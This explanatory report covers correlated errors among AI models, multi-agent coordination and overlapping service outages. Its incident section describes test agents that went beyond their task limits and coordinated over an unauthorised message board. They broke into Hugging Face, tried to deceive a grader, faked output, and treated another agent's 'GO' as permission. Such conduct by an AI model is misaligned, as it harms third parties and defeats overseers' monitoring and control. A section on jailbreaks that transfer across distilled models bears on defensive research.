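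*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It reports a much more dramatic figure, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. Independent teams do not fail 17 times as often as a single agent, however. The third column below is calculated from the success rates.

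| Structure | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents with a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and direct contact | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail 1.9 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another limit for cases where errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result. In those cases, a team of *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. The teams in the main comparison had at most four agents, so this limit would be at most four times.

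The 17.2 figure is an estimate of the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents generated. It is hard to interpret because independent agents do not coordinate, and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures among them. This measure did not predict success by itself once they allowed for other differences between teams, although its relationship with success was less favourable on tasks that single agents already did well.

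Their count of factual errors is more useful. Teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Teams that made fewer errors did not always complete more tasks, because a team had the same total reasoning budget as a single agent and spent some of it on messages.

The effect depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, agents could research different parts of a question at once, and a coordinator raised success from 35% to 63%. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the last, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and the teams only 17% to 35%. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the item in three steps, while a coordinated team split the work into unnecessary jobs.

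The design also put the independent teams at a disadvantage, because the software joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. A vote could have removed some of the errors, provided the agents did not all make the same ones.

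## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors are independent, because both are usually right. Suppose two models with independent errors each answer 80% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Both are right on 640 questions and both are wrong on 40. If each question has one right and three wrong options, and the models choose among the wrong options at random, they will choose the same wrong option on about 13 of those 40 questions. In total, they give the same answer to about 653 questions.

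Many researchers therefore look only at the questions that both models get wrong, and compare the share of matching answers with the one-third expected by chance. That share doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Two models with exactly the same weaknesses would fail together on 200 questions instead of 40. A company that uses one model to check another needs both numbers, because the check fails whenever both models make the same mistake.

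### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of over 350 models. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, pairs of models gave the same answer to 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. All these models are now at least eighteen months old.

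Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. For example, a model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Buying both would have given a customer very little variety.

On HELM, more accurate pairs of models tended to agree more when both were wrong. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. Shared origin mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which mostly covers open models that anyone can download and adapt. There, sharing a company added 7 points and sharing an architecture added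 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a more refined measure. It corrects for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Probabilities matter because a model that puts 51% on an option and one that puts 49% on it hold almost the same view, even if their final answers differ. The measure is

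*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree 81.3% of the time. If they instead agree 88% of the time, they exceed that baseline by 6.7 percentage points out of a possible 18.7, so *κ* is 0.36. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

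Majority voting among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but majority voting can't identify which model is right.

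### Failures by every system at once

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems from 2020 to 2022 that recognised spoken commands, emotions in faces, or the tone of a review. For each task, it compared three systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The table shows four of the study's eleven datasets. The third column is the product of the three systems' error rates.

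| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Food-delivery reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improvements to individual systems did little to help the people whom every system had failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 303 of its errors on the food-delivery reviews, but none of these errors were on reviews that both rival systems had also misjudged. Across all the improvements in the study, errors that every system made were 27% of those a system could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct.

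Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling the faces that all three systems got wrong, and they argue that these cases were not simply hard, because difficulty depends on who is answering. Toups told Stanford HAI in *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that they could not trace the cause because the companies had not disclosed the training data. People also share mistakes. On images of skin conditions, two dermatologists were right or wrong together even more often, relative to chance, than three AI models were.

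Later work with language models is more reassuring. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely all failed the same person. The results may differ partly because at least one success is much more likely among 50 models than among three.

The effect of shared mistakes on an individual depends on how many systems evaluate them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a different language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the gap between 0.3% and 20% overstates the harm. In a related simulation with limited jobs, employers made the best hires when they used the latest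 models from several companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

As the theory of shared models showed, correlations between pairs of models are not enough to calculate how often all of them fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) confirms this with a proof and two tests. On a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models failed together on 5.2% of them, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. On a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, the 52 models never all failed on the same question.

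### Forecasts and estimates

Leaderboard questions have answers that a model may have memorised, whereas many real decisions depend on estimates and predictions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that had been resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between each pair of models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of the models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, but the average correlation barely changed when Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were very confident and right.

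These large correlations need to be compared with a baseline. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors include the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlated. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters each toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 30% and 70%. Their forecasts are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from a 2014 study that used different questions.

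All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault. Consulting a second model would not have corrected this error. Spiro found no sign that forecasters on Metaculus started making the same errors as the models after ChatGPT appeared, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated.

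The market experiment by Begin and colleagues avoids the problem with outcomes because it records only whether each agent chose the right answer. For agents running on different models, the average correlation was 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model. The 2.2 is calculated from the effective-number formula because the experiment compared only four models, all small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B). The agents also answered questions about common misconceptions instead of forecasting events, which probably made shared errors more common than in a real prediction market.

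*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.59, at which 30 estimates are worth only 1.65 independent ones. When the same model was asked twice, the correlation was 0.91. Errors were not measurably more correlated within a model family than between families, so choosing models from different brands would not have made the estimates measurably more independent.

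### Attacks that work on several models

A shared weakness is more dangerous when someone is looking for it. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many different attacks it takes to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. For a group of eight, the number would range from one, if a single attack worked on every model, to eight, if each model needed its own.

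Researchers tested open models before and after distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. For eight models from five developers, the average number of attacks needed fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after all eight were trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and to 3.8 after further training on output from Claude Opus 4.6. For six models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

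Testing one model at a time would have missed much of this change. In a third group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5%. Part of the decline may come from the extra training, regardless of which model supplied the text. Giving each model a different teacher would show how much of the effect comes from sharing a teacher. The tests used models that an attacker can download and inspect, so they do not show how many attacks would break the leading companies' hosted models.

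### What a second model adds

Companies often guard against errors by having a model from another family review the first model's work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. The researchers read each model's judgements from its internal activity as well as from its written answers. With one method of reading the internal activity, errors had a correlation of 0.36 in pairs from the same family and 0.26 in pairs from different families. However, the share of false statements that both models accepted was only a little lower in different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With a second method, the share was slightly higher in different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

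The reason is that joint errors depend on how often each model is wrong as well as on correlation. If both models accept a false statement with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both accept it is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20%, cutting *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both models err from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate from 20% to about 17% would have the same effect with *r* still at 0.36. A less accurate reviewer from another company can therefore be a worse choice than a more accurate one from the same company. Particular pairs varied far more than the averages, from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the two models one intends to use is better than choosing them by brand.

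Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they asked each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If two models both answer yes to both questions, each must have made a mistake. After the researchers adjusted for the models' general tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It cannot detect errors when two models give the same wrong answers without contradicting themselves, which is the more worrying case.

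Models used as judges also give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues found this in all nine judges they tested, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B, grading without an answer key, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

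### Shared data, similar training and distillation

The most obvious possible reason why models from different companies make the same mistakes is that they learn from much of the same text. *Picking on the Same Person* showed in experiments that shared training data makes smaller systems fail the same people, but nobody outside the leading AI companies can run that test on those companies' models. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters overestimated and underestimated the same kinds of events as the models did, as one would expect if the models had absorbed human biases from their training text. The comparison used only five categories of question, so the match could be due to chance.

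Similar training after that stage may add to the effect. Developers usually train a model to give the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly. Begin and colleagues compared open models before and after this preference training. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one about nine times larger. This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike, but not that it makes different companies' models more alike. Goel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that it does, because the trend towards similar mistakes they found was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

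Distillation has the most direct evidence across different models, which comes from the attack experiments. It could also explain why two brands with no announced connection behave alike, since a developer can train on a rival's output without saying so. But the experiments measured weaknesses to attack, and no one has yet shown that distillation affects ordinary errors as much.

In a September 2026 study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou looked for signs that would help a buyer predict which models will fail together. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, and compared the answers using a file-compression program. Such programs save space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts that compress much better together than separately have patterns in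 common. The researchers subtracted the part of the similarity that came only from the length of the texts and the characters in them.

Models whose answers had fewer patterns in common were less likely to give the same wrong answer on other tests. This held on all ten benchmarks, but the relationship was weak. The average correlation was −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation. It weakened to −0.11 with a better measure of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after allowing for differences in pattern, so two models can express different opinions in conversation and still make the same mistakes.

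Groups of five models chosen with the method for their different patterns gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under a majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain is small partly because the available models differ so little.

### Are the questions to blame?

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each fail 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each model fails 30% of the questions overall, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would fail the same 9% of questions. But they will both fail the same 13%, even if their errors are independent within the easy questions and within the hard ones.

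Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. The chance rate of one third assumes that models are equally likely to choose each of the three wrong options. If three-quarters of the wrong answers to each question go to one tempting option, two independent models will give the same answer to 59% of the questions they both get wrong, which is almost exactly the rate on HELM.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this the basis of the main objection to the whole line of research. Garg was also an author of the study that produced the 60% figure. They reanalysed the same leaderboards with a standard model from educational testing, in which

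*P*(correct) = Φ(*aθ* + *d*)

Here *θ* is the ability of the AI model, *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns the total into a probability. They fitted the formula to each answer option separately, so it could also account for tempting wrong answers. Any remaining correlation would suggest that models agree for some other reason. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

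This does not prove that the HELM models are independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models. If every model in the sample has the same false belief, the calculation will count the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared to have no excess agreement, although they presumably share much of their design and data. The similarity between them became visible when the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

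Goel and colleagues considered question difficulty as an explanation and dismissed it, because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Their check would have missed the effect of tempting wrong answers on questions of ordinary difficulty. Whether to attribute that effect to the questions or to the models is partly a matter of definition. If nearly every model picks a wrong answer that few people would pick, it seems fair to call that a weakness the models share.

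Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers justify their choice of models and questions, try several reasonable baselines, and investigate when the results differ. Some findings hold up well by that standard. Models on the Hugging Face leaderboard still formed two clusters after the reanalysis, and the clusters matched the models' developers and families better than they matched the type of question. Comparisons that use the same questions are also fairly reliable. In these, copies of one model shared more errors than different models did, and distillation reduced the number of attacks needed for the same harmful requests. Tieman and Markou's result is also partly protected because their baseline accounts for how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question.

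The dispute matters less to a company that wants one model to check another. If both models accept the same false invoice, the check has failed, whether the models share a flaw or the invoice is confusing. But the cause matters to anyone choosing a fix, because a more varied set of models will not help with an invoice that would mislead any reader.

The claim that better models make more similar mistakes is less secure. Accurate models get most ordinary questions right, so a larger share of their errors will come from questions with very plausible wrong answers. Errors in the answer key also make models' mistakes look more similar. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, two perfect models will each score 97% and agree on all their supposed mistakes. The study of numerical estimates flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly having the wrong answer in the key. Removing them changed the models'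 average error per question by only about 5%, but the study tested small models, which make many more errors of their own than the leading models do.

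## Incidents and field studies of interacting agents

Incidents can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. One well-documented case proves that a behaviour can occur, but not how often, because estimating that requires knowing how many similar groups of agents worked without trouble.

The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had its own task and was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them began to communicate, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack without any human telling them to.

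These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own account the same day, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

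### From one request for help to a shared project

Each task told an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. Some of the flaws cannot be exploited in that way. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others.

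On 8 July, an agent with one of the impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents on a server they all used to download software. It left a note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that wrote the first note apparently thought the others had all discovered messaging at the same time.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task without exploiting the flaw. They could have submitted these codes and received full marks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would also check the record of their work and reject any code obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this grader, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

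The mistake was hard for the agents to correct. An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it could not tell the others what had happened. New agents learned from the message board that the grader was strict. About 95% of the agents in the attack also ran on the same model, so asking another agent rarely meant asking a different model.

### A coordinator, volunteers and quarrels

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same impossible task arrived. It had a much larger computing budget, and the first agent gave it all its notes. The second agent delegated lines of work to other agents, which passed parts of them on.

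Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Most assignments came from other agents, and different coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face, so stopping the first coordinator might have slowed the group without ending its work.

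The agents also developed rules, using words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared work. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. No one wrote to the first mailbox, but other agents copied the second agent's version. Agents often understood messages that seem too short to make sense alone, perhaps because the readers were copies of the writer with similar tasks.

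Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers with little computing budget left. One volunteer tried something that could crash it permanently and never posted again. Other agents then warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Another agent promised to take part and then asked for a delay. A recruiter urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent decided to go ahead, but it is not clear whether it did.

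These sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of a passing score. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt when it judged the risk to its task too high. However, Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work, and many agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit.

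Coordination also broke down. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another asked everyone to leave a shared file area alone, then found that someone had changed it anyway. OpenAI quotes a complaint about agents that blocked other agents' work and ignored requests to pause.

False predictions also spread among the agents, and the group did not reliably correct them. One agent claimed, on very little evidence, to know when the agents' computing environments would next restart, and told a team to prepare. Other agents soon showed that it was wrong. A later prediction of the same kind persuaded some agents to hurry their plans, but the restart did not happen.

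### How nearly everyone joined the attack

The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for information about the grader. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way to obtain private data from the company. A second agent repeated the method and posted it on the board. Over the day, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

The figure of over 90% is a share of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Some took part only briefly. Roughly 200 of the 700 attackers were outside this group, so they must have found the board later.

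The 533 agents had already looked for ways to cheat, found a channel they were not supposed to use, and stayed, so their behavior does not show that nine out of ten agents in general would join an attack if they saw others doing it. Even if OpenAI had started only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would be 6% of them. Anderson suggests that the agents on the board may have been easier to influence because the group helped them justify what they were already doing.

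Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each one's motives. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Login details or computing resources for general use | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
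| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the program they had to exploit reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of the agents were therefore not following orders, and only a minority gave helping others as a reason. The attack seemed useful for each agent's own task. Agents also used each other's behaviour as an excuse. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles Vaid's finding that agents copy a cheat they have seen succeed, but nobody ran the same agents without a message board, so it is unknown how many would have attacked on their own.

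Agents sometimes went ahead despite doubts because another agent told them to. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission, although the second had no authority to give it.

A few agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left. The group rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access, even though it was breaking into a company at the time, because an agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). No agent is known to have tried to alert a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it.

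The attack slowed at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until 20 July.

The group achieved some things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent could not have. For example, the other agents learned a little from the volunteers' experiments about what happened after an agent submitted its answer. But the agents never found a general way to deceive the grader they imagined, and Wijk and colleagues cannot tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

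### What each investigation covered

OpenAI traced the incident back to the spring, examined how it had trained the models, and reviewed its own response. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concentrated on what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the safeguards were adequate.

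The two accounts differ on motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first described the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. In August, it still called the search for solutions a primary driver, but added that many agents continued the attack because of their beliefs about the grader. Wijk and colleagues consider the grader the more important reason. In their analysis, it was the main motive for about 60% of the agents that joined in the busiest hour, compared with about 30% for solutions and earlier attempts. Their explanation is more convincing because the agents could already produce the correct codes, but the percentages come from AI labels that the investigators had no time to check closely.

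Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI clearly told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

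Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. It did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models. They could not question the model that drove the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. On the first two visits, the investigators had at most about 285 transcripts, which covered a minority of the attack. By the third visit they had about 1,300, and they could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in that set.

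The investigators' descriptions of what the agents were thinking are less certain. There was far too much text for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. At least 96 transcripts contained output that agents had faked, although all the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

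### How unusual were the conditions?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Several of OpenAI's choices also made an attack more likely.

The company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests and turned off the filters that normally block such work, in order to measure the models' full ability. It later tested the models with the software and standing instructions from its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, attempts to break into systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of their previous rate. Even so, a company running tens of thousands of agents might still have a few that try, and a single note was enough to start the message board. The greater benefit of the commercial setup may be that fewer agents would respond to such a note.

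OpenAI's automatic monitors, which read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests either. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though someone would still have had to act on the alert. On 27 June, after a different security alert, staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity later made the server crash, and OpenAI rebuilt it in early July. The rebuild incidentally erased the messages, but agents started a new board within days.

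Most of the attack came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of its copies had far larger computing budgets than customers can buy, and agents that were allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. But the behaviour was not limited to the prototype, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, made up about 5% of the attackers. The two models' rates of joining can't be compared, because neither report gives the total number of agents that ran on each.

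The role of training is harder to judge. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents (helpers that a main agent starts and directs), and it believes the prototype extended this habit to agents it had never been told to work with. During one training run, the rate of serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply while the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, which fits OpenAI's explanation. However, the prototype also trained while agents were already using an improvised message board, so it may have learned the habit there. Comparing the prototype with a similar model that had no training in teamwork would help to separate the two explanations.

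Other conditions are ordinary, since companies also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, run many copies of one model, and let the copies share storage. The unusual conditions probably explain why the group became so large and went so far. Agents with ordinary safeguards might still use a shared folder to make contact, which could be harmless or even useful.

According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

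### Six agents and twenty researchers

Researchers can also deploy agents in a realistic setting and see what goes wrong. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues did this in *Agents of Chaos* with six agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and access to chat servers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

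The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program for setting up a personal AI assistant. Shapira and colleagues deliberately ignored its security advice against giving strangers direct access to an agent. Humans started most of the agents' actions. The researchers wanted to show that certain weaknesses exist and did not try to estimate how often agents fail.

Most of the failures they describe in detail involve one agent and a person, such as an agent that gave a stranger other people's emails. A few arose between agents, with varying amounts of human help:

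- A researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages and always ask a follow-up question. They kept this up for about an hour and then stopped by themselves. In the meantime they had designed a set of rules for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for. The researchers provoked the exchange, but not the new project.
- In another attempt to start a loop, a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with its supposed twin. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did not step in. Flux sorted it out after about six minutes. The researcher had set up the conversation, but the confusion was accidental.
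- An agent outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. The password was fictional, and a researcher had given it to Ash and later asked it to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash wiped its own email program instead, which left the email untouched on the provider's server, and then wrote about the episode online. The researchers provoked Ash's blunder but did not ask for the accusation, though somebody else may have prompted the agent that made it.

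A false alarm led to the loop experiment. Ash and Flux seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later emerged that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going.

The same uncertainty affects research on public platforms for agents. Ash had published its account on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Moltbook registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. The number of registrations does not show how many agents are active, how many people run them, or who decides what they post. Ash, for example, wrote its own post, but only after its owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and publish the summary.

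A study that counted Ash's post as spontaneous would overstate how much agents do on their own. Researchers could not detect the mistake from the text alone, so they also need the instructions each agent received. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not find ideas spreading very successfully on Moltbook, and this problem affects their finding less because human prompting would tend to make ideas seem to spread more easily than they do.

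## Outages and withdrawals of AI services

Outages are easier to document than misbehavior by AI agents, because AI providers publish status pages that record when a service fails and recovers. On 3 September 2026, these pages showed that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems during the same period of about an hour and a half. The table gives the times in UTC, which was seven hours ahead of California.

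| Service | Start | End | What the provider blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |

The table combines reports from WIRED, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, which give some times that differ by a few minutes. OpenAI applied a fix after 34 minutes, so the worst of the overlap was probably shorter than it appears from the official times. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident. None of the providers named a common cause.

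The overlapping outages left some customers without an obvious alternative. Duke University's IT department warned its users about problems with OpenAI's services and later added that Claude was having problems too (Duke University OIT, *AI*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* that programmers using coding agents lost all three of the usual choices, but thinks three hours of downtime doesn't justify rebuilding a company's systems.

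### Shared computers or switching users?

The best evidence for a shared cause concerns Claude and Grok. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes Grok. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceX apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage. SpaceX did not name them, but its partners include Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus II.

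Claude's users also saw "Overloaded" errors, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). A sudden loss of servers would produce such errors, but Claude had shown the same ones during an outage ten days earlier, so they don't specifically point to Memphis. One Claude model had also failed for 19 minutes that morning, starting almost an hour before Grok's problems began. Anthropic uses several other companies' data centres and has not said whether the Memphis outage affected it.

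No published source connects the ChatGPT outage to Memphis. Some news coverage blamed a failure in one region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck found no such failure in Azure's official history. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

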